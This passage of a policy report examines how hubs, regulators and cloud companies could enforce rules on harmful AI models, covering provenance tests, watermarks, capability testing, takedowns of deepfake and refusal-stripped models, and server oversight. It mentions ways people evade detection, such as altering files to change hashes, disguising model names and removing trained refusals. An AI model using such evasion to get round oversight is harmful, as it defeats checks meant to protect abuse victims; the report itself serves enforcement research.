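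Across 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Four earlier tests, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, identified between 7 and 19 percent. Much of the gap came from prompt formats, because many of the suspect models were designed for chat prompts and some of the originals for plain text. When all the models were given plain text, the best earlier test identified 81.6 percent and Stemma 89.8 percent.

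Stemma's success with distilled models matters because distillation leaves no trace in the weights. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it. They also warn that a score is statistical evidence and should never be the sole basis for enforcement.

Results for image generators are weaker. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image models on the same 400 captions. The differences between their fingerprints matched the known family tree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. This weakness matters because offenders use altered image models to make abuse images.

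### Marks that developers plant

Before releasing a model, a developer can plant a *fingerprint* by training the model to respond unusually to secret prompts. The developer can later try those prompts on a suspected copy. This method works on a hosted service and needs no control models, but it can't help with a model that is already public without a fingerprint.

Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can also become undetectable after a model is fine-tuned, merged with another, compressed or pruned (has parts removed). Few developers seem to use provenance methods such as watermarks. Casper and colleagues found no mention of these methods in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, although some developers may use them without saying so.

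Detecting a planted fingerprint also requires a strict threshold. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) ran the detector for one such fingerprint on ordinary questions that should not trigger it. For Qwen2.5-7B without any fingerprint, the p-value was 0.014, which would count as a false detection at the usual 0.05 threshold.

An output *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the text or images a model produces. It lets someone trace an output to a model without having the model. Hosted providers can add the pattern on their own servers. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any watermark that a separate program adds, and Tse and colleagues note that people can also remove labelling that the developer built into the weights. According to Mai and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning removes image watermarks.

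A watermark that is the same in every downloaded copy of a model identifies the model but not the user. But if police find a watermarked image on a seized computer that also holds the model, they have some evidence that the owner made the image rather than downloaded it.

### Testing what a model can do

A *capability test* measures a model's abilities directly, regardless of where the model came from, for example with questions about laboratory work or computer attacks. It is the only one of these methods that could catch an independently trained dangerous model. It can also clear a derivative that has lost the dangerous ability.

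Testers have to run the model, often many times, and Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem. A low score may only mean that the testers used poor prompts, or that the model needs a little fine-tuning to show the ability. Abilities can also be spread over several files. Many people customise image models with *LoRAs*, small add-on files that adjust some of a model's weights. Someone can make an abuse generator by combining a general image editor with a LoRA trained on one person's face, even though neither file is an abuse generator alone.

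Testing whether a model can make abuse images by generating them would create illegal material. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to test for this ability, but that provision is not yet in force, and the United States has no equivalent. An alternative is to feed random noise through a model and its LoRA, without producing a picture, and use software to classify the pattern of internal activity. A hub could use this method to screen uploads, though Mai and colleagues say it still needs work on other kinds of model and on evasion.

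Some laws also depend on the intent behind a model. The British act bans image generators made with the intention of producing child abuse images, and a Texas law covers AI systems developed or distributed with that sole intent. Many general-purpose image models can produce explicit pictures, so a capability test can't establish intent. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under these laws, but they expect courts to rely on how people advertised a model, where they shared it, and the prompts and file names found with it.

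### Most alarms can be false

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose a hub holds 2 million models, of which 1,000 are forbidden, and a test catches 95 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 950 forbidden models and 19,990 lawful ones, so only 4.5 percent of the 20,940 flagged models are forbidden. The table shows how this share changes as the false-alarm rate falls.

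| False-alarm rate | Forbidden models flagged | Lawful models flagged | Share of flagged models that are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 19,990 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 950 | about 2,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 200 | 83% |

Published accuracy figures can therefore be misleading, because researchers usually test on sets with a far higher share of forbidden or related models than a real hub has. Li and colleagues reran the test by Nikolić and colleagues on their own models, using 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones, and measured 99.32 percent precision and 91.25 percent recall. That means 146 correct reports and one false alarm. At the same rates, the imaginary hub would get about 910 correct reports and 830 false ones, and precision would fall to 52 percent.

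Small samples are another problem. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false accusations in 107 difficult comparisons, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent, which would mean more than 50,000 false accusations on the hub.

The problem is manageable where the weights are public. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to sample a 7-billion-weight model, so 100 machines could sample 2 million models of that size in about four weeks. The hub could then run the independence test, with a very strict threshold, on any model that looks similar to a forbidden one. Enforcement only requires comparing uploads with a list of forbidden models and their relatives, not mapping the ancestry of every model on a hub, which Casper and colleagues consider impractical.

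According to a study that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so the hub cannot rely on what uploaders declare. A person should still review each match before the hub removes a model, because the uploader may have a licence or the model may be a lawful one derived from the same parent as the forbidden model.

Models behind hosted services are harder to recognise, because tests that use only a model's answers don't separate related from unrelated models by as wide a margin. An investigator can use such a test to choose which companies to ask for records, and a court or regulator could then order access to the weights.

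### Choosing a test for each rule

| Rule | What the agency or owner has to show | Suitable evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one exact file | The file is the same | Hash | Any change to the file |
| Ban on a model and its derivatives | The model derives from the forbidden one | Comparison of weights; provenance test | Distilled copies; lawful siblings |
| Licence terms | The model derives from the owner's | The same, or a planted fingerprint | Services that hide their weights |
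| Ban on models above some level of ability | The model has the ability | Capability test | Cost; abilities that testers fail to bring out |
| Ban on models made for abuse | Someone made or adapted it for that purpose | Advertising, prompts and training data, supported by technical tests | Models found without any context |

A ban on a named model and its derivatives is the easiest of the broader rules to enforce on a hub, because the weights provide strong evidence of where a model came from and officials don't have to agree on what counts as dangerous. But it covers harmless derivatives and misses equally dangerous models from other developers. A ban based on ability is closer to what lawmakers usually care about, but much harder to apply to millions of files. A sensible compromise would be to test the original models for dangerous abilities, then use provenance tests to find their derivatives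 and let uploaders show that a derivative is safe. This would still miss dangerous models made by fine-tuning safe ones.

### Models on private machines

All these methods require access to a model's weights or its answers. Outsiders can get the weights from a hub or answers from a hosted service, but they can get neither from someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which records who obtained the model but not what they did with it. People also share models through private forums and messaging channels, which a hub's scans don't cover.

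Outsiders usually get their first evidence from a model's output. An image may carry a watermark. For text, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether someone produced a passage independently of a developer's model. The test looks for traces that the order of the training data leaves in the model's text. But the developer has to supply its training data, and the test is expensive to run, so it is more useful for a large collection of suspicious text than for one threatening email.

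This evidence helps most against people who have to send or publish something to do harm, such as scammers and pupils who circulate fake nude pictures of classmates. Someone who makes abuse images and keeps them may go unnoticed until the police seize the computer for another reason. Someone who asks a private model for help with a biological weapon may produce nothing that anyone else sees before an attack.

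## What happens when hosting sites remove models?

When a hub deletes a model, people can no longer find it where most of them would look, but copies often survive on other sites and on the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Two large studies published in 2026 counted such copies and concluded that removing one original, or cleaning up one hub, achieves little. Their figures are more encouraging than that conclusion, because a few accounts hold much of the surviving material and many of the files are on a hub whose rules already prohibit them.

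### How a hub enforces its rules

Hugging Face's upload policy bans "sexual content created without explicit consent" (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). The site relies heavily on user reports to find violations. Someone has to come across the model, understand what it does and flag it, and then a moderator has to act. Hugging Face left some models of real people online for nearly five months, despite several requests to remove them.

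Hubs also scan uploads, but mostly for security threats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 comparison of hubs, found active and documented scanning only at Hugging Face. Its software looks for malware, files that could run hidden code when opened, and passwords left in by mistake. A model that passes gets a "Safe" label, which means that it probably won't attack the user's computer, but a model that generates abuse images could get the same label.

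An uploader can also *gate* a model, so that people have to identify themselves or accept terms before they download it. Often they only have to share a username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). This may deter people who don't want to be identified. But Meta's gate for the first LLaMA was much stricter, and the model still leaked after about a week.

Civitai, the best-known hub for image models, lets users post *bounties*, which are rewards for whoever makes the model or picture they describe. The site shows a warning on some bounties that involve a real person. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that the warning appeared on 85.6 percent of bounties for non-explicit deepfakes but only 58.3 percent of bounties for explicit ones.

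Moderators can delist a model, which hides it from search results but leaves the file up. They can also delete it or ban the account that uploaded it. Bans can be efficient because a small number of people upload a lot of the material. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as imitating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between them. The label was used loosely, since one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the models, and one of them had uploaded 975. However, a banned user can open another account.

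How hard a hub tries to remove models depends partly on who owns it. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the hub would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run these models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them available. But it also has far more to lose from an abuse scandal than a small hub does.

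### What payment companies did to Civitai

Journalists had repeatedly reported on the nonconsensual sexual material that people made with models from Civitai. The site changed its rules most sharply in 2025, when it was about to lose its income from card payments.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. That spring it banned some kinds of adult content and restricted images of real people because a payment company had asked it to, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The payment company dropped the site anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for the site's own currency, which they spend on generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned all models of real people, citing stricter regulation as one reason.

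Users asked why Civitai didn't restore its old rules, since the new ones had failed to save its payment account. Civitai answered that specialist payment companies would not even begin talks without the new rules. The site therefore remained under the same pressure after losing the payment company that had first applied it.

This fits the old expectation that payment companies make effective gatekeepers, but their pressure works only on a site that relies on card payments, so it would not work on an archive that charges nothing. The payment company also asked for limits on adult content that went well beyond deepfakes.

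After the ban, deepfake makers organised an effort to save more than 5,000 models of real people and upload them to Hugging Face. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 33,804 such models on Civitai before the ban, so the rescued models amount to about 15 percent of that total. Wagner and Cetinic note that others may survive on people's own machines or in private channels. Strangers can't search for those copies as they could on Civitai.

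### Image models on eight hubs

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for image generators whose makers openly advertised them for uses that hubs prohibit. They took 99 keywords from the policies of seven hubs and searched for them on those hubs and on an archive site with no content policy, which produced 42,906 candidates. They then used an OpenAI language model to classify each candidate based on its title, tags, description and sample pictures. The model classified 23,947 as image generators for a prohibited use.

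A model counted as "prohibited" if any one of the seven hubs forbade or restricted what it offered. The largest group, with 17,499 entries, makes sexualised poses. Only three hubs restrict these, and neither Civitai nor Hugging Face is among them, so thousands of the models probably broke no rule where they were hosted. The count also includes 9,065 models that copy characters or other intellectual property. Much smaller groups cover the uses that most worry lawmakers: 1,105 models put minors in sexual contexts, and 935 imitate real people, which all seven hubs forbid.

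Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 of 23,947 models, or 40.76 percent, were copies that a hub had mirrored from somewhere else. The archive accounts for 8,318 of these copies and consists entirely of entries for models from other sites, so the overall percentage doesn't show that forbidden models spread everywhere. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of the 15,629 models, or about 9 percent, were labelled as mirrored. Wang and colleagues counted each version and each copy separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller than 23,947.

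The archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, which made up 11.99 percent of the archive's entries and about 4 percent of all the models in the study. These percentages don't measure how likely a removed model was to survive on the archive, because that depends on how many models Civitai deleted in total. For example, 997 models would be about 91 percent of 1,100 deletions but only 5 percent of 20,000.

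Of the archive's entries from April 2025, 79 percent came from Civitai and appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the policy influenced where developers published. Bulk copying by the archive or its volunteers seems a better explanation, because so many entries appeared on one day and the archive is designed to mirror other sites. The number of new models of the prohibited kinds that developers published on Civitai also hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

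The archive has no content policy to enforce, but it mostly links to files stored on other sites. Contributors are instructed to keep the files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which 424 accounts had uploaded. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, including 365 of the models in the study. Hugging Face could therefore break many of the archive's download links by enforcing its existing rules, much as the closure of Megaupload broke links on other pirate sites.

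Hugging Face's moderators are unlikely to learn of these files from users. About 80 percent of the repositories have a blank description or none, and fewer than 12 percent have the site's label for adult content. Someone who comes across a list of thousands of unexplained files has little reason to report it.

The same problem limits the study's search, which could find only models whose makers described them. Wang and colleagues still found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words with symbols or odd spellings. But their search missed any model that avoided the keywords altogether, so they treat the study's total as a lower bound.

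Classification software can also mislabel permitted models as harmful. Two experts checked a random sample of 500 models and found that about 12 percent of the harmful uses the software had assigned were wrong. That is accurate enough to estimate the size of a problem, but a hub that automatically deleted models at that error rate would remove a lot of permitted work and harm people who had only described a model carelessly.

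Some developers use moderation software against one another. Four of them put 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models. If someone copied one of these models to a hub with strict political rules, the hub's moderation software might delete the copy because of the phrases.

### Half the copies in three accounts

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers language models that people had modified to remove their trained refusals. The company searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471, which it calls originals, along with 8,164 compressed copies that others had made of them. A language model sorted the models, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgment, so the counts are less certain than those of Wang and colleagues.

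At least 1,055 accounts produced original models, and 61 percent of those accounts published only one. A separate group of about the same size made the compressed copies, but three of its accounts produced 52 percent of them.

10a Labs concludes that deleting originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability", because each has been repackaged 2.4 times on average. This is probably true of popular models, but the copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of them, more than nine each. The other 3,279 originals average just under two, and some presumably have none, so deleting those would remove them from public view. Deleting originals quickly would also help, because the people who make compressed copies take the originals from public pages. WizardLM 2 was copied within the few hours before it was deleted, but it was a famous release from Microsoft,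 and most of these models are obscure.

The company also calls the copying stage the ecosystem's "narrowest point", which suggests a target for selective enforcement. But the three accounts are not equally good targets. Models without safeguards made up 80 percent of the largest account's output, 74 percent of the second's, and at most 6 percent of the third's. The third account's owner converts models of every kind and has published more than 26,000. Banning that account would remove 364 of the copies along with far more ordinary models, so a hub should delete the individual files instead.

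Removing half the copies would also make far fewer than half the models unavailable. If each compressed copy independently has a 52 percent chance of belonging to one of the three accounts, a model with three copies has only a 14 percent chance of losing them all. Even then, the original model may still be online, and anyone with modest skill can compress it again.

Other accounts might also take over the work. The largest of the three takes requests from users through a partly automated system, and those users would look for someone else to ask. Output can grow quickly. Production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a programmer released software in late 2025 that automated the job.

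The second-largest of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere. It doesn't report how many copies there are or whether anyone replaced the account, so the disappearance is weak evidence for either side of the argument.

The best reason to target compressed copies comes from the 1,643 applications using such models that 10a Labs found on GitHub. One separate download service, where installing a model takes a single command, appears in 43 percent of their instructions, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent. New applications started to multiply in mid-2025, as that service matured and months before the jump in new models. Developers seem to use whatever is easiest to install, so making the models harder to install may reduce their use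 even if all the originals stay online. Hugging Face can't do this alone, since the other service sets its own rules.

A hub could reasonably leave up a model that never refuses and still remove a version that someone advertises for fraud. Such a model is useful to novelists and security researchers as well as to criminals, and 10a Labs classified 25 percent of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

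### What the law requires of hubs

In most places a hub has to remove a model only if someone complains and another law already makes the model unlawful.

American copyright law protects a host from damages over its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it removes a work promptly after a valid notice from the owner. If the uploader objects, the host restores the work 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues. Meta used this procedure against copies of LLaMA. The procedure helps only owners who want a model removed, and it depends on the untested claim that copyright covers model weights. After Cox v. Sony, a host that ignores notices probably risks less than it used to. For most other civil claims, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American websites from liability for what their users post, but it doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges.

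The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the notice-and-takedown rule of the 2000 directive. It also requires hosts to give people an easy way to report illegal content and to explain removals to uploaders. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also hear appeals, prioritise reports from approved expert organisations, and suspend users who frequently post illegal content or file baseless complaints. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

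The Act's definition of illegal content can cover a model because it isn't limited to text or pictures. But what counts as illegal depends on other EU and national laws, so if none of them forbids a model, the hub may keep it, however dangerous it is. The strictest duties, to assess and reduce risks to society, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Hugging Face has worldwide.

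U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers images but not models. Its official summary refers to "nonconsensual intimate visual depictions", and a file of model weights doesn't depict anyone. To request removal, the person in the picture, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual and give contact details, according to the National Law Review. If a woman finds a model trained on her face, with ten explicit sample pictures beside it, the hub must take down the pictures within 48 hours of her request, but the Act gives her no way to make it remove the model.

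Hubs that display users' pictures probably have to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for user-generated content. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* notes that nobody yet knows how broadly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, will read the word "service".

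The TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove images took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It had already written to large companies. The list published by the campaign group NCOSE in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* includes Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Reddit, but no company whose main business is a model hub. The FTC also warned 12 sites that offer to undress people in photographs, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. By early December, the agency appears not to have sued anyone under the Act.

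Some American states have targeted the technology itself. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make a deepfake. Kamachee and colleagues cite it as a law that covers models, but it is unclear whether a hub that only stores the file counts as a "provider". Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology in 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for such apps or for xAI but considers the ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The lawsuit may show how precisely a legislature has to describe a tool it bans.

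### Sharing lists of removed models

Wang and colleagues propose that hubs tell one another what they remove. A hub that deletes a model would send the model's hash or another identifier to other hubs, which could check their own files and trace mirrored copies. Online companies already do this with known abuse images.

A shared list of hashes would suit the copying that Wang and colleagues observed, because people who archive a model usually want the original file, and a hash can identify unaltered copies. If Civitai had sent Hugging Face the hashes of the real-person models it banned, Hugging Face could have recognised such copies when they were uploaded, instead of waiting months for someone to report them. Checking a hash takes almost no computation and works even when a repository has no description.

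Some uploaders would alter their files to change the hashes, so hubs would also need to compare weights. But the hash list would catch people who don't know about it or don't bother to evade it.

Disagreement about the rules is a harder problem. Nearly everyone agrees about abuse images, but hubs disagree about most of what Wang and colleagues counted. If every hub deleted whatever any other hub had deleted, the strictest one would set the rules for all, including any political rules its government imposed. Each entry should therefore record why the model was removed, and each hub should decide for itself which reasons to act on. Models that sexualise children and sexual models of real people are the obvious place to start.

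A shared list also spreads mistakes. When one hub wrongly deletes a model, the model's maker can publish it on another, but a wrong entry on a shared list could shut the maker out everywhere. The maker should get notice and a chance to appeal, and one successful appeal should correct the entry for every hub. Hubs would also have to keep the list private, because a public one would work as a catalogue for people who want the models.

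### Does harmful use fall?

Counts of models and copies cover only what is publicly listed, and nobody has measured whether people make fewer abusive images or commit fewer frauds after a hub removes the models used for these purposes.

The closest evidence concerns images. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed, saying that a service provider had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three other forums. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had followed the same path as the deepfake section before the two events. They estimated the effect from the gap that opened between the two afterwards.

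Deepfake activity rose: one forum's section had 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and another's had 103 more. A board where people ask others to find or make sexual images gained almost 3,300 posts a week, though there were too few comparable boards to rule out chance with much confidence. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without suppressing it.

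Displacement can't explain all of the increase. By an earlier count, the closed site had collected 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the first forum alone gained more than five times that many per week. Its increase also began in March, before either event. Image generators were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts but not the posts of ordinary pornography used for comparison. So the study is good evidence that a new law and one closure did not stop the growth, but it doesn't show how much faster deepfakes would have grown without them. The study also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything under the Act, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on the three forums.

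Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get round them, because many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. Piracy offers some support for this, since modest obstacles moved some casual pirates to legal services. But removing models may do less to stop people who ask others to make the picture, because they don't need to find a model themselves. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the request board, and 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private people such as a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. A few skilled users with saved copies can fill all these requests, so removals would have to discourage those users, who are the least likely to depend on a hub.

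A removed model may also have a lawful substitute that is nearly as harmful. Wang and colleagues compared 170 of the specialised models in their study with the general-purpose models they were built from, using software to rate the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on the uses they were built for, and the general models averaged 3.07 on the same uses. The gap is probably wider for a private person's likeness, which a general model has never learned, than for generic violence or nudity.

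A hub could learn more about the effects of removal by deleting forbidden models in batches, in random order, and comparing what happens to each batch. It could measure how soon copies reappear, how often people download the closest substitutes, and whether requests for the same kind of picture rise or fall on public boards. This experiment would miss private use, but it would separate the effect of removal from the general growth in deepfakes. Hugging Face could start with the account that disappeared and check whether downloads of the same 936 models moved to other accounts or stopped.

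## Can rules be enforced through the companies that run models?

Unlike a pirated song, a large AI model is hard to use without a company to run it, so a government can enforce rules by inspecting that company, fining it or giving it orders. This works only while the model is too big for ordinary computers, and small models keep gaining abilities that only large ones used to have.

### How much memory a model needs

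A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its fast memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moonshot AI publishes it in a 4-bit format, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, probably because the format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights and keeps some parts at higher precision.

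| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Typical machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Good laptop |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 2.1 TB | 520 GB | Server |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Server with eight top-end chips |

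Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for K3 to serve many customers efficiently. Analysts expect few users to run it on their own machines because of the cost, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*.

A computer with too little memory to hold a model can still run it, but slowly. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, or about 52 gigabytes, for each word fragment it writes. The owner could keep the weights on a fast drive and load them as needed. At 10 gigabytes a second, each fragment would take about five seconds and a page of text about an hour. K3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a hard question could take a day or more. That is too slow to be useful to a business, but someone with a single dangerous question might wait.

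### Would a ban reach the people who matter?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments can use this dependence on companies to enforce a ban. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers a ban on all open-weight models a terrible idea, and instead proposes outlawing specific models that fail a mandatory safety review, because a review without that threat would be ineffective. Anyone who wanted a forbidden model would have to get it from a hub like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. The remaining use would go underground, and ordinary companies would avoid it just as they avoid buying stolen credit cards.

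MacCarthy quotes the opposing view of the AI reporter Tony Peng. Peng says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway.

Peng is right about who can get the files. The first LLaMA spread by torrent, without a hub, and a ban on K3 today would leave copies on drives all over the world. MacCarthy's argument is much stronger when it comes to running K3, because someone with a copy still needs a server to use it properly. Peng's objection is decisive for a model that runs on a laptop, because its users need neither a hub nor a cloud company.

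A criminal could easily afford to rent a server, even for a large model. If a top-end chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour, or less than $2,000 for a weekend. Enforcement therefore depends on whether anyone will rent the criminal a server. MacCarthy accepts that the hard cases are companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and wants governments to cooperate on them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that thirty countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, and that the United States and China have nearly half of these sites. A treaty could manageably extend such cooperation to all thirty countries, but an offender would need only one server in a country that stayed out.

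A ban enforced this way would be most effective against harm that takes a lot of computing, such as a fraud operation that holds thousands of conversations a day, and much less effective against someone who needs a few answers about a biological weapon.

A ban on a model burdens lawful users more when they have no good substitute. If another model does the same work at a similar price, a business loses some time switching. If not, the business pays more or does without, and some of its staff may use the forbidden model anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people from auditable services to unauditable ones. A government could reduce this problem by letting vetted researchers use a forbidden model on a monitored cloud service.

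### Finding out what a business runs

A government can ban businesses from using certain models without controlling the model files. Companies have assets to lose, so the threat of a fine is more credible against them than against an anonymous downloader. In July 2026, the US government reportedly wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models (Cooper 2026, Engadget).

Rules are hard to enforce through companies because it is difficult to find out which models they run. In a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models was widespread but hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. Those buyers may break a ban without knowing it.

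Spending records are little help, because an open-weight model may cost nothing to obtain. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese models, but neither had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

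But the committees learned all this by asking the companies for documents. A large company has records, lawyers who will advise against lying to an investigator, and staff who know what it runs. If 200 employees know about a forbidden model and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. A regulator could therefore enforce rules fairly well on large companies by making them keep an inventory of their models, asking suppliers to declare what is in their products, and rewarding people who report violations. These measures would work much less well on a firm of three people.

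Companies also have trouble keeping their own staff from using banned AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A fair law would punish a company that chose a forbidden model or ignored warnings, but not one whose employee evaded reasonable controls.

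Businesses would also need time to comply. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. If a ban took effect overnight, such a company would have to shut down a service or break the law. A grace period does little harm when the concern is gradual dependence on a supplier, but it defeats the purpose of the ban if the model is dangerous enough to need stopping at once.

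### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, and they sell access to AI models in two main ways. In a *managed service*, the cloud company runs the model and customers send it requests. NVIDIA, for example, offers K3 on its own service. A company that runs a managed service can leave a forbidden model out of its catalogue, log requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts.

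Customers can install whatever they like on a *rented server*. The cloud company knows who is paying, which chips they have rented and how much data they send and receive. It might notice someone download 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face, but encryption normally hides which files they were. Electricity use doesn't distinguish K3 from a copy with its safeguards removed, because both do the same arithmetic.

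| What the company can learn | Managed service | Rented server | Rented server with encrypted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which chips, and for how long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which model is running | Yes | Only by searching the machine | Only if the chip reports it |
| What users ask it | Yes, if it keeps logs | Only by searching the machine | No |

A cloud company controls the physical machine, so in principle it could read a customer's disks and memory. But a hospital that processes patient records on a rented server expects the company not to. Some newer chips encrypt memory while it is in use, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A law that made cloud companies search every server would have to ban this protection or get around it, and would expose every customer's data to catch the few who break the rules.

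*The Open-Weight Paradox* favours a less intrusive method called *attestation*, in which a chip issues a signed statement of what it is running. The cloud company could then check the model without reading the customer's data. The paper acknowledges that older hardware and the scale of the task make this hard. A statement that identifies a model by its hash would also miss a fine-tuned copy of a forbidden model, because fine-tuning changes the hash. The cloud company could prevent this by running only approved models, but then every clinic that fine-tuned a model would need permission to use it.

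Identity checks intrude less on customers than searches do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not have covered customers who ran a model someone else had trained. A rule for running models could spare the owners of small websites by applying only to customers who rent eight or more top-end chips at once, about as many as K3 needs.

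Checking a customer's identity raises the chance of punishment, because police who trace an attack to a rented server can find out who rented it. The check doesn't show the company what the server is doing, and determined offenders will use stolen identities or front companies, as money launderers do at banks. But this takes effort and gives investigators something else to find.

Cloud companies can also act on outside evidence. If an agency suspects from a public service's answers that the service is running a forbidden model, the agency can ask a court to order the cloud company to preserve the server and open it for inspection. This intrudes on privacy far less than constant monitoring does.

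### How long the hardware barrier lasts

Compression is unlikely to make K3 small enough to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI trained the model to work at 4 bits per weight, which already achieves most of the easy reduction in size. At 2 bits it would still need 700 gigabytes. A workstation with 512 gigabytes of memory could hold it only at less than 1.5 bits per weight, which would probably make its answers much worse.

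Small models that learn to do what large ones do are a bigger threat to the barrier. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, or train the small one on better data. In March 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has 30 billion weights and needs about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached that level with unreleased models when the contest took place in July 2025. On this test, the best laptop-sized model was about eight months behind the frontier.

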